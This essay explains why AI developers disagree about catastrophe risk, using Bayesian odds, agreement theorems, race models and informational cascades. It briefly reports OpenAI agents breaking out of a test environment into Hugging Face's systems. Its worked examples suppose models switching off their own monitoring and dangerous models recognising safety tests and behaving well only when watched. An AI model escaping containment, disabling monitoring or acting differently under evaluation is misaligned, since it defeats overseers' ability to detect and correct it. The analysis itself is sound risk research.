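# Why AI developers disagree about catastrophe risk, and when they follow one another

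## How far apart developers' estimates of catastrophe risk are

A catastrophe risk estimate, often called "p(doom)" in the field, is the probability that a person or company assigns to artificial intelligence (AI) causing a civilisation-scale disaster. The estimates that attract most attention come from the leaders of companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known of these developers, also called laboratories. They see much of the same evidence about what such systems can do, but their leaders disagree widely about the danger. At other times, the same companies make similar releases or issue similar warnings within a few days of each other. Both patterns raise an older question about how people form beliefs while competing with and watching one another, and most of the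 research on that question was not about AI.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two main routes to catastrophe. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. Concern about losing control mostly involves superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human, and alignment, the problem of making AI systems keep to human intentions and values. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in an interview covered in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* that he believes no laboratory has solved alignment. So at least some of the people who disagree about the odds of catastrophe agree that alignment is unsolved.

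### The estimates

Few leaders give a percentage. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave one at a conference in 2025. Axios' *Amodei on AI* reported it together with a remark by Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. Elon Musk of xAI gave a range at a summit in Saudi Arabia. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, includes that range and the position of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg in its company-by-company record of leaders' statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI would not give a figure or a range when a reporter stopped him in Washington, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thinks precise percentages are "nonsense because no one knows", as TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen* summarizes his view. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker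 Nvidia gives the lowest estimate, and Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* quotes him at length.

| Leader | Estimate | Date | Event | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | 2025 | AI's future goes "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
| Musk, xAI | 10–20% | 2024 | AI "goes bad" | none | Future of Life Institute |
| Pichai, Google | "pretty high" underlying risk, but optimistic | 2025 | "p(doom) scenarios" | none | Axios |
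| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "non-zero" | undated | p(doom), not defined | none | TeamDay |
| Altman, OpenAI | "very low" | July 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | none | TMZ |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | no estimate; "longer-term theoretical risks" | 2024 | AI deceiving people | none | Future of Life Institute |
| LeCun, AMI Labs, formerly Meta | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | reported September 2026 | p(doom), not defined | none | Axios |
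| Huang, Nvidia | 0% | September 2026 | the end of the world | by 2030 | Tom's Hardware |

In the autumn of 2026, several of these people used sharper language but gave hardly any new figures. Musk joined the September calls for a slowdown with the sentence "Dario is right". Asked about a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade, Altman said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate and called a risk of that size unacceptable, according to Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026). In November, TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) still presented Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as someone who finds the takeover risk overblown.

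The heads of the frontier laboratories give estimates ranging from "very low" to 25%. That is a large gap, though its size depends on what Altman means by "very low". The table also includes an estimate of zero, from a company that mainly sells the hardware on which others train their models.

### Different disasters, different deadlines

Only Huang's row in the table gives both a recognisable event and a deadline. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found many expert forecasters too vague to be held to account. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a date and wait. Harford notes that waiting is not wholly satisfactory when the forecast is that everyone will die. But stating the event and the date would at least show whether two people disagree.

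The estimates concern different events. Extinction is one way for things to go "really, really badly", but so is a permanent dictatorship or a collapse that leaves survivors. Amodei's 25% therefore means that his probability of extinction is at most 25%, and it could be much lower. If he thought that one in ten of these bad outcomes ended in extinction, his figure for extinction would be 2.5%, which someone might well call "very low". (The one in ten is hypothetical; he has not published such a breakdown.) Loss of control is another event. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In a longer version of his view, in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks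 containment*, Christiano expects permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and adds that most people "could" die if that happens. This is a chain of conditional claims, with no overall probability given.

Developers' estimates are also harder to compare because someone who gives a low estimate for one catastrophe may still be seriously concerned about another. LeCun and Zuckerberg worry about a disaster that most people wouldn't count as an AI takeover. LeCun told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI" is the biggest danger, and Zuckerberg said in 2024 that he loses sleep over an untrustworthy government or company having very strong AI.

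Deadlines matter just as much. A project that Tetlock helped to set up has AI forecasters put probabilities on disasters of various sizes, and for AI killing roughly a billion people their answer, in Harford's account, is under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Same forecasters, same event, and the upper bound moves by a factor of ten. Or take Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who did much to found modern AI. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, gives his estimate of extinction as 10% to 20% within three decades. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put it above 10% within one decade, in September 2026. The two sound alike. Yet if the danger were spread evenly over time, Hinton's range would come to about 3.5% to 7% per decade, so that Hubinger's figure is a good deal more alarming. (An even spread is a simplification, since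 most people who worry about superintelligence expect the danger to depend on when it arrives.)

Amodei objects to giving a single number. In a CNN interview of September 2026, described in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI Could*, he complained that a fixed percentage makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice". He argued that the chance of disaster is very low on the right path, and could be even higher than the figures people quote on the wrong one. This is a fair complaint, but such a view still implies an overall estimate. Somebody who gives disaster a 2% chance on the good path and 48% on the bad one, and thinks the two paths equally likely, holds an overall estimate of 25%. That figure alone does not show the reasoning behind it. Two leaders might agree entirely about the technology but give different estimates because they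 disagree about whether governments and companies will behave sensibly.

The numbers may mean very little. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", which presumably applies to his own estimates too. Yet in a BBC interview reported in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and thought it "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1%. He has no method for arriving at a figure but still rules some figures out, which seems defensible. Part of the spread may also reflect differences in how people express uncertainty. Axios suggests that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who may have been just as uncertain, told Royle "It's not zero" and declined to guess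 further.

### Belief, statement and conduct

The table records what leaders say, which may differ from what they believe and from what their companies do. Outsiders cannot observe leaders' beliefs and can only infer them from their statements and their companies' actions.

Altman's record shows how hard it is to infer what a developer believes from what he says. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", warning in 2023 of "lights out for all of us", and writing in 2025 that life through the transition would feel "impressive but manageable". In July 2026 he called the risk "very low". That same month, OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Mint reported that he reacted by saying "we're in a different league now". These quotations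 are consistent with Altman changing his mind several times in good faith, but also with him holding one view throughout and fitting his words to the audience. He made the "very low" remark on a trip to meet lawmakers.

A company's conduct is also an unclear guide to how much risk its leader sees. The leader of a laboratory that keeps building might think the danger is small, or might think it is large but see no use in stopping alone. Musk gave an unusual third reason in 2025, when he told an audience that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to a bad outcome, since he would at least like to be alive to see it. Leaders who state a higher risk also don't hesitate more in every decision. In September 2026 Altman put off OpenAI's stock market listing to a later year and cited safety, while Anthropic, whose chief executive had named the higher figure, went on preparing its own, according to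 Prothom Alo. A listing is a poor measure of caution, though, because companies have other reasons for choosing a date.

One person's view of the risk may also not be shared across their company. Hubinger gave his figure as a personal view, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Anthropic has not adopted it. He also rates the risk from present models as low. At Google, DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks, whereas Pichai told a 2025 summit that the biggest risk could be "missing out".

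### How evidence moves an estimate

Some simple probability theory helps to sort out where such differences could come from. A prior is the probability that somebody holds before taking in a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence enters through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Then:

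posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a model under test tries to switch off its own monitoring, and this behaviour is three times as probable if the danger is real. A leader with a prior of 10% goes from odds of 1:9 to 3:9, which is 25%. A second leader with a prior of 1% goes from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same test, but the gap between them has grown from 9 to 22 percentage points. The first leader's odds are still eleven times the second's. To get from 1% to 25%, the second leader would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 33.

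Two leaders who both start at 10% can still diverge if each has a private signal, meaning evidence that one developer has and its rivals lack, such as unpublished test results. One leader sees the alarming result and moves to 25%. The other's laboratory runs a different test, and its clean result has a likelihood ratio of one third, which moves that leader to odds of 1 to 27, or 3.6%. From outside, this pair of estimates looks almost the same as the last one, but here the laboratories could resolve the disagreement by exchanging results. If the tests were independent, the two ratios would cancel and both leaders would return to 10%. In the earlier case, they had nothing left to exchange. Two people can also reach 25% and 3% by disagreeing about the likelihood ratio of the same test.

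Taken literally, Huang's 0% would mean that no evidence could change his mind, because prior odds of zero multiplied by anything are still zero. He probably meant that the risk is negligible by 2030. But he gave no date in July 2026, when he told Axios (2026) that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense".

### Why the estimate matters in a race

An AI race is a competition in which the winner gains by arriving earlier, while everyone shares the danger that speed creates. Each developer has a reason to go faster than it would alone, and a company that slows down bears the disadvantage itself while everyone benefits. How far this reasoning applies depends on how large the danger is.

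Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work this out in a model with two firms. Each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and its hazard (the chance per unit of time) never falls as the gap widens. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

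If both firms race, profits grow at α − β. If both move only as fast as safety does, they grow at *g*(α − β). Racing together therefore buys extra growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), at the price of exposure to the disaster. Two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold do at least as well by pacing themselves when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β),

where λ is the effective hazard, a single constant rate that sums up the danger of racing from that point.

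As an invented example, suppose safety advances at half of full speed and joint racing raises profits by 10% a year. The cutoff is then a hazard of 5% a year, or about 39% over a decade. A firm convinced of a 10% risk per decade would be well below the cutoff and would prefer to race, because it counts disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh observe that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms also care about everyone else's losses.

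In the full analysis, a pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by departing from it. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. In a middle band both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the hazard is high, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Danger in the model depends only on the leading firm, so that firm can reduce it by stopping. If the danger is large enough, stopping is worthwhile even for a firm that cares only about profit. If capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes cheating on joint restraint more attractive.

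These results come from a model, and nobody has measured the hazard or the cutoffs for real laboratories. The two firms in the model also know the hazard, whereas Amodei and Altman can only estimate it. Still, a leader presumably acts on the hazard he believes in. One who believes it is in the low region would race whatever his rivals say about restraint, and one who believes it is in the high region would look for a way to slow down. Disagreement about the estimate could then be enough to keep a race going.

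Agreement among developers might not end the race, even if their estimates were equally gloomy. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race between firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the forerunner of superintelligence. Speed improves a firm's chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the chance of doom but delays arrival. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. This can happen without anyone being confused. In a made-up example, AGI is worth −10 to the firm that builds it and −30 to the firm that watches a rival build it, so both would prefer that nobody built it, but each would still rather be first.

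## When rational developers should agree, and when they need not

A leader who learns that a well-informed rival puts the risk at ten times his own estimate may have learned something about the risk. The rival may have seen a test result that he has not, or may have started from a more pessimistic view, and how far he should revise his estimate depends on which is true. Statisticians and economists developed a theory of such disagreements for ideal reasoners, without AI developers in mind, so its implications for real laboratories are inferences. The theory gives conditions under which disagreement should disappear. If two developers continue to disagree, at least one of those conditions does not hold for them.

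### The agreement theorem

The central result is a theorem from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people have quite different information.

A common prior means that the two would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. The theorem also assumes that both update by Bayes' rule, which for yes-or-no questions is the odds formula given earlier. Finally, it assumes that their estimates are common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

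Aumann thought the proof mathematically trivial. Suppose it is common knowledge between two leaders that one puts the probability of danger at 25% and the other at 10%. In every situation that their common knowledge leaves open, the first leader would say 25%, whatever her private information, so the danger must be real in 25% of those situations, weighted by the prior. By the same reasoning, the second leader's estimate means it must be real in 10% of them. Both percentages describe the same situations, with the same weights because the leaders share a prior, so they cannot differ.

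Two rational people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann showed this with an example that has four equally likely states of the world. An event happens only in states 1 and 4. One person, Ruth, can tell whether the state is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. The other, Paul, can tell only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, Ruth's probability for the event is 1/2 and Paul's is 1/3. Paul knows Ruth's figure because it would be 1/2 in any state, and Ruth knows Paul's because it would be 1/3 in both state 1 and state 2. They still differ because Paul doesn't know that Ruth knows his figure. He can't rule out state 3, in which she wouldn't know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

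Now suppose Paul says "one third" aloud. Ruth already knew that the state is not 4, but his statement makes this public. If the state were 3, she would now know that the event had not happened, and her estimate would drop to zero. She instead repeats "one half", so Paul learns that the state is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 as well.

### How exchanging estimates produces agreement

This works in general for two people who share a prior and take turns stating their probabilities. After each statement, the listener rules out every situation in which the speaker would have said something else, recalculates, and replies. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, restate a theorem they proved in 1982 that if the number of possible situations is finite, the two must eventually stop changing their minds, and when they do, they agree. They must stop because a finite list of situations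 can shrink only so many times. Once a statement no longer eliminates anything for either person, both estimates are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they must be equal.

The two laboratories described earlier, which both started at 10% and reached 25% and 3.6% after private tests, could return to 10% by exchanging their results, but honestly announcing their estimates is enough. Suppose each test gives an alarming result with probability 75% if the danger is real and 25% if it is not, so that an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a clean result a ratio of 1/3. The second laboratory knows that the first started at 10%, so it can infer from the 25% that the first laboratory's test was alarming. The first likewise infers a clean result from the 3.6%. Each then multiplies its own odds by the likelihood ratio of the other's result, and both return to 10% without exchanging any data.

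Averaging the two estimates would have given about 14%, which is wrong. Rational people who exchange estimates are reconstructing each other's evidence, and this can take them outside the range in which they started. If both tests had been alarming, both laboratories would have announced 25% and seemed to agree already. But each would have learned of a second alarming test, and both should then have gone to 50%. (This holds if the tests are independent. If both laboratories had run the same published test on very similar models, the second alarm would add little.)

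The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted on the website Econlib, call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". How good a summary it is depends on the question. When the question is whether the danger is real, and the evidence on each side is independent, a rival's estimate contains everything a listener needs, if the listener also knows the rival's prior. It contains less when the question is about a quantity, such as the unknown bias of a coin, which was Aumann's example. Someone who thinks every bias equally likely and sees one toss land heads will give heads a probability of 2/3 next time. Three heads and a tail lead to the same figure. If neither person knows how many tosses the other has seen, each may reasonably give more weight to his own, and they may need to exchange estimates several times before they agree. Similarly,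 a laboratory that gives its model a one in three chance of misbehaving in the next trial might have run one trial or a thousand.

Agreement may also take many rounds. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two rational people can keep repeating different figures for any number of rounds before suddenly agreeing. In *Rational Dialogues*, they later proved that almost any finite exchange could be the start of a rational one. For example, both people might say 25% twice and then jump together to 75%. So a transcript of executives' public statements cannot establish that any of them is irrational, however stubborn they sound.

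Claims of certainty are the exception, because Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis treat a probability of zero or one as a claim to have a proof, which a rational partner must accept at once. So if Huang meant his 0% literally and another leader answered the same question with a higher figure, they could not both be rational participants in such a dialogue.

Developers can agree on a risk estimate without learning what their combined evidence shows, so exchanging results can do more than exchanging estimates. Suppose one laboratory has recorded how a model behaves when it can tell it is being tested, and another has recorded how it behaves when it can't. Suppose also that the danger is real exactly if the two behaviours differ, and that good and bad behaviour are equally likely and independent in both settings. Each laboratory then puts the danger at 50%, whatever it has seen. When they announce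 their estimates, they agree immediately and learn nothing, although comparing their records would show whether the danger is real.

### Secret results and doubtful announcements

In Aumann's account, two people's posteriors become common knowledge when they tell them to each other "and trust each other". Developers who compete for customers, staff and the goodwill of governments may not trust each other, because each has some reason to sound safer than its tests suggest.

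Distrust can keep the two laboratories above from agreeing. Suppose the first suspects that its rival reports half of its alarming results as clean. A clean announcement then has a probability of 62.5% if the danger is real (25% honest, 37.5% dishonest) and 87.5% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 5/7, compared with 1/3 under honest reporting, so the first laboratory moves from 25% to about 19% instead of 10%. If the second laboratory was honest and believes the first, its estimate is 10%. They share a prior and have both reasoned correctly, but they remain nine percentage points apart. This is consistent with Aumann's theorem, because the first laboratory does not know the second's real estimate.

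If the rival would announce a clean result whatever it found, the ratio is 1 and the first laboratory stays at 25%. An alarming announcement from a developer with a motive to reassure should count in full, since only a laboratory with an alarming result would make it. But a listener might also suspect the opposite motive, such as a hope that others will slow down or that governments will burden smaller competitors, and would then discount alarm too. The chance of dishonesty in this example is invented, but a little suspicion is enough to remove most of an announcement's effect. A laboratory that wants its rivals to believe a reassuring figure therefore has to let somebody check the results behind it.

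Honesty would not be enough either. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman found four assumptions in Aumann's proof that the usual statement of the theorem omits. It must be common knowledge what the shared prior is, that everyone updates by Bayes' rule, that everyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that everyone updates only on things that are true. For each of these conditions, Lederman constructed cases in which the condition holds but is not common knowledge, and people's estimates still differ. So two laboratories could reason impeccably from the same prior and still disagree because one thinks the other may have drawn its conclusion from a faulty test.

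Aumann noted that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias, and he mentioned a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people disregard unpleasant information. A leader who believes that commercial hopes or fear have biased a rival's estimate will not treat it as a reliable summary of the evidence. If both leaders think this about each other, exchanging estimates stops bringing them closer to agreement.

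In practice, developers' statements don't meet even the theorem's basic conditions. It applies to two people's posterior probabilities for the same event, but Amodei and Altman estimate the probabilities of different events. A phrase such as Hassabis's "non-zero" is compatible with almost any evidence, so a listener can infer almost nothing from it.

### Different starting points

Now suppose the evidence is public and everybody is honest, but leaders start from different priors. One might reason from the record of earlier technologies, none of which has ended civilisation, and put the risk of catastrophe at 2%. Another might reason that a more capable species tends to displace a less capable one, and put the risk at 20%. If both then see the same alarming test and agree that its likelihood ratio is 3, their estimates rise to 5.8% and 43%. As with the earlier priors of 10% and 1%, the gap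 in percentage points widens although neither leader is biased.

The worried leader's odds stay 12.25 times as high as the calm one's however many such results they share. The gap in percentage points keeps changing, as a run of independent alarming results of the same strength illustrates:

| Alarming results | Worried leader | Calm leader | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 2.0% | 18.0 |
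| 1 | 42.9% | 5.8% | 37.1 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 15.5% | 53.7 |
| 3 | 87.1% | 35.5% | 51.6 |
| 4 | 95.3% | 62.3% | 33.0 |
| 5 | 98.4% | 83.2% | 15.2 |
| 6 | 99.5% | 93.7% | 5.8 |

Bad news first widens the gap between the two developers' estimates, then narrows it as both approach certainty. Good news of the same strength narrows the gap from the start, with a single clean result lowering the estimates to 7.7% and 0.7%. A growing gap between developers after a frightening incident is therefore poor evidence that somebody is interpreting it in bad faith, since differing priors alone can produce one. People do interpret evidence in favour of what they already believe, and that could add to the gap.

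Still, the pattern is fairly restrictive. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* aims to illustrate that, without a common prior, it is not true that "anything can happen". If two leaders see the same evidence and agree on its likelihood ratio, the ratio between their odds must stay the same. If that ratio changes, one of them has seen other evidence or they disagree about what the test means.

When two people disagree about what a piece of evidence means, learning it can move their estimates in opposite directions. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, gives the example of two polling experts and an election in which each of two parties has two candidates. One expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning, and the other gives it 7/12. Both then learn who won the primaries. The first expert considers the first party's nominee the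 weaker of its two candidates, while the second considers the same nominee the strongest in the race. Their estimates move to 1/3 and 2/3. Nielsen and Stewart prove that estimates diverge in this way exactly when the evidence has a likelihood ratio below 1 for the person with the lower estimate and above 1 for the other.

A clean safety test could lower one developer's estimate of the risk and raise another's. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that both start out thinking a model is 10% likely to be dangerous. The first thinks a dangerous model would pass the test 30% of the time and a harmless one 90% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 and lowers the estimate to 3.6%. The second expects a dangerous model to recognise the test and behave perfectly, passing 99% of the time, while a harmless one makes honest mistakes and passes 90% of the time. The ratio is then 1.1, and the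 same pass raises the estimate to 10.9%. Both developers have applied probability theory correctly, but they disagree about how dangerous models behave under test.

### Whether different priors can be rational

This leaves open whether sensible people can have different priors. The economist John Harsanyi thought they could not. In Aumann's summary of his view, people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities, so any difference must come from something that one person has seen and another has not.

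Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists so readily agree with Harsanyi. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, a person's preferences determine both their utilities (how much they value each outcome) and their probabilities. Economists let utilities differ from person to person, since nobody thinks it irrational to like coffee more than tea, and Morris asks why probabilities should be the same for everyone. In a passage that Lederman quotes, he also uses Aumann's theorem against the assumption, arguing that people with common priors could never publicly disagree about anything, yet apparently rational people do so all the time.

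This argument is strong but not conclusive. Lederman's cases show that people with a common prior can publicly disagree if we drop the further assumptions about what everyone knows. Aumann thought that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, but then pointed out that people who disagree may suspect each other of bias. Nyarko (2010), in *Most games violate the common priors doctrine*, found that among all the combinations of beliefs that players in a game could hold about each other, those consistent with a common prior have measure zero, much as a line within a square has no area. But reason or a shared education could still lead people to beliefs in that tiny set. The result is a reason not to assume common priors by default, but it leaves open whether people ought to have them.

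The most developed case for common priors looks at where priors come from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, imagines each person before he had any beliefs, uncertain about which prior nature would assign to him and to others. He calls the probabilities of this imaginary earlier self a pre-prior. He then imposes a consistency condition, which for two people and an event *E* reads

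*q*₁(*E* | *p*₁, *p*₂) = *p*₁(*E*),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two people's priors and *q*₁ is the first person's pre-prior. In words, your prior should equal what your earlier self would have believed on learning that nature had assigned these particular priors to the two of you. The other person's prior has disappeared from the right-hand side. Once your earlier self knows your prior, learning the other person's gives no further information about *E*.

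Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite or infinite. If they attribute this to their priors, each must believe that his own prior would have been different had the universe been different, and that his colleague's prior follows the truth only to the extent that it follows his own. These are strong claims, since a person who inherited a gene for optimism did not inherit it because optimism was warranted, and his more pessimistic sister got her genes by the same random process. Anyone who accepts that he and a rival could just as easily have had each other's priors, whatever the truth, must have the same prior as the rival to be consistent.

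In the case of AI, the argument is a problem for a leader who explains his 2% by saying that he has always been an optimist, and equally for a colleague who explains her 20% by a gloomy temperament. It is also a problem for anyone who appeals to experience, because Hanson counts what people have learned over a career as information they could share, not as a prior. But the argument does not establish which prior the two leaders should both have, which could be 2%, 20% or something else.

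One can resist Hanson's argument. His condition governs the beliefs of a self that never existed, which he himself calls counterfactual, and someone might see no reason to be consistent with them. He also does not require pre-priors to be common, so two leaders who disagree about how human judgement about new technology came about can satisfy his condition and keep their different priors. And any belief has some accident in its history, so a person who discarded every view with an arbitrary origin would have nothing left to reason from. By Hanson's own account, his paper has not persuaded the field. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a blog post written twelve years after the paper was published, he counted 17 citations and mentioned eight rejections before publication. Citation counts are a bad guide to whether an argument is sound, though, and a leader who treats his prior as a matter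 of taste still has to explain why it should track the truth any better than his rival's.

### Why long-run evidence may not settle it

The priors may not matter in the end. In the table above, the calm leader and the worried one are less than six points apart after six alarming results. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a very general version of this convergence in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that two people who start with different priors and watch the same stream of data indefinitely will come to agree about the whole future of that stream, so long as neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up this condition as being "not too opinionated". Nielsen and Stewart prove that under a mildly weaker condition, a person must be certain that the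 two will either reach consensus or polarise, but can no longer be certain of consensus.

Under Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, people's forecasts of further data merge, but developers mostly want to know what the data mean. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies two people who watch the same endless series of signals to learn which of two states the world is in. In the textbook version, both know how often each signal occurs in each state, so the long-run frequency reveals the state and they end up agreeing. In the paper's version, they are unsure of those frequencies.

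Suppose, for example, that two developers both start with a 10% probability that the danger is real. They follow a long series of public safety tests, and 30% of the tests turn out alarming. The first developer thinks a 30% rate is four times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. The second expects testers to provoke harmless models into looking bad, and thinks a 30% rate is four times as probable if there is no danger. The first ends at 31% and the second at 2.7%. They now agree that the next test has a 30% chance of being alarming, and ten thousand more tests will only confirm that rate. In the table, every new result multiplied the odds again. Here the whole series is one piece of evidence about the danger, which multiplies the odds once, by 4 for the first developer and by 1/4 for the second, and further tests add no more evidence.

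Acemoglu and colleagues show that even small doubts about the tests can cause serious trouble. They can add a vanishingly small uncertainty about the frequencies to any textbook model and make both people almost sure that their beliefs will end up significantly different. Each person is nearly certain that he will learn the truth himself. He is also nearly certain that the other will get it wrong, because the frequencies he expects to see may be ones that the other would read the opposite way. This can happen when people think that surprises in the frequencies become rarer only gradually as they get larger, but not when they think the decline is very fast, as under a normal distribution.

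The same analysis implies that when developers' views converge, the agreement may not last. When there is little uncertainty, two people's beliefs can come very close and stay close for a long time while the data give only coarse information, then separate as the two people begin to use finer detail.

More alarming results can reasonably make someone less worried. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with nuclear inspectors. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites is close to proof. But if the inspectors find it everywhere in the country, they should begin to suspect their instruments. Developers would have the same reason to suspect a safety test that raised an alarm about every model, including small ones that plainly could not hurt anybody. They could reasonably disagree about when alarms had become common enough to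 cast doubt on the test.

Catastrophe risk is particularly hard to learn from frequencies, because civilisation-scale disasters caused by AI have no past rate, and developers cannot observe hundreds of them to learn which warning signs come first. They can repeatedly observe signs such as failed tests, escapes from test environments and deceptive answers, and may eventually agree about how common these are. But they never get to test how those signs lead to catastrophe, so differing assumptions about that link can survive any amount of shared data. The theorems about merging also describe an unlimited stream of data, whereas developers have a few years of results from models that keep changing, and the same test may mean something different for this year's model than it did for last year's.

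Two developers could find out how much of their disagreement comes from interpreting evidence differently. Before running a test, each could write down the probability of an alarming result if the danger were real and if it were not, then divide the first by the second. If their ratios matched, any remaining disagreement would come from their priors or from evidence they had not shared. If one ratio were 3 and the other 1.1, they would know before seeing the result that they disagreed about how much an alarming one should change their minds.

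## Copying rivals' release decisions

Developers who distrust each other's announcements can still watch what their rivals do. A laboratory that releases a powerful model has presumably tested it, and a rival with a similar model can infer that the tests went well enough. But a release reveals much less than a stated risk estimate, because it shows only that the estimate was low enough for the laboratory to accept. People who learn from one another through yes-or-no decisions can all settle on a choice that their combined evidence would have ruled out. In the early 1990s, economists explained how this happens using examples such as restaurants and journal submissions, so applying it to AI laboratories is an inference.

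### How one choice can override the next

Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people arrive one at a time. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person sees this and infers that the first person's tip favoured A. Her own tip for B cancels that out, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A too. Since she would have gone there whatever her tip, the third person learns nothing new from her choice. All hundred people end up in A, although together they have overwhelming evidence for B.

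Everybody in this story behaves sensibly, but by joining the queue at A, the second person unintentionally harms the people behind her. If she had been someone who always followed her own tip, the third person would have known that it favoured B, and everyone from then on would have chosen B.

In the same year, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this process an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade starts when someone's best choice, given what others have done, no longer depends on their own private signal. Their action then reveals nothing about that signal, so the next person faces the same decision and makes the same choice. Unless something new happens, the cascade lasts forever, even if the choice is wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch proved that if signals take a limited number of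 values and none of them is conclusive, a cascade almost certainly starts eventually.

### Laboratories deciding in turn

The following case applies the model to laboratories, with invented numbers. Several laboratories have built very similar systems, which are either all dangerous or all safe. They share a prior of 10% that the systems are dangerous. Each runs one private test, which gives the right answer 80% of the time, and the tests are independent. A laboratory releases its system if its estimate of the danger is below 20%, and otherwise holds back. The laboratories decide one after another, see all the earlier decisions but not the test results, and know that everyone reasons in this way. (The 10% concerns one generation of systems, so it is not an estimate of the risk from AI as a whole.)

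An alarm is four times as probable if the systems are dangerous, and a clean result is four times as probable if they are safe. The odds formula then gives the estimates in this table:

| Earlier decisions | Estimate before own test | After a clean test | After an alarm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.7% | 31% | Follows its own test |
| Released | 2.7% | 0.7% | 10% | Releases either way |
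| Held back | 31% | 10% | 64% | Follows its own test |
| Held back, then released | 10% | 2.7% | 31% | Follows its own test |
| Held back twice | 64% | 31% | 88% | Holds back either way |

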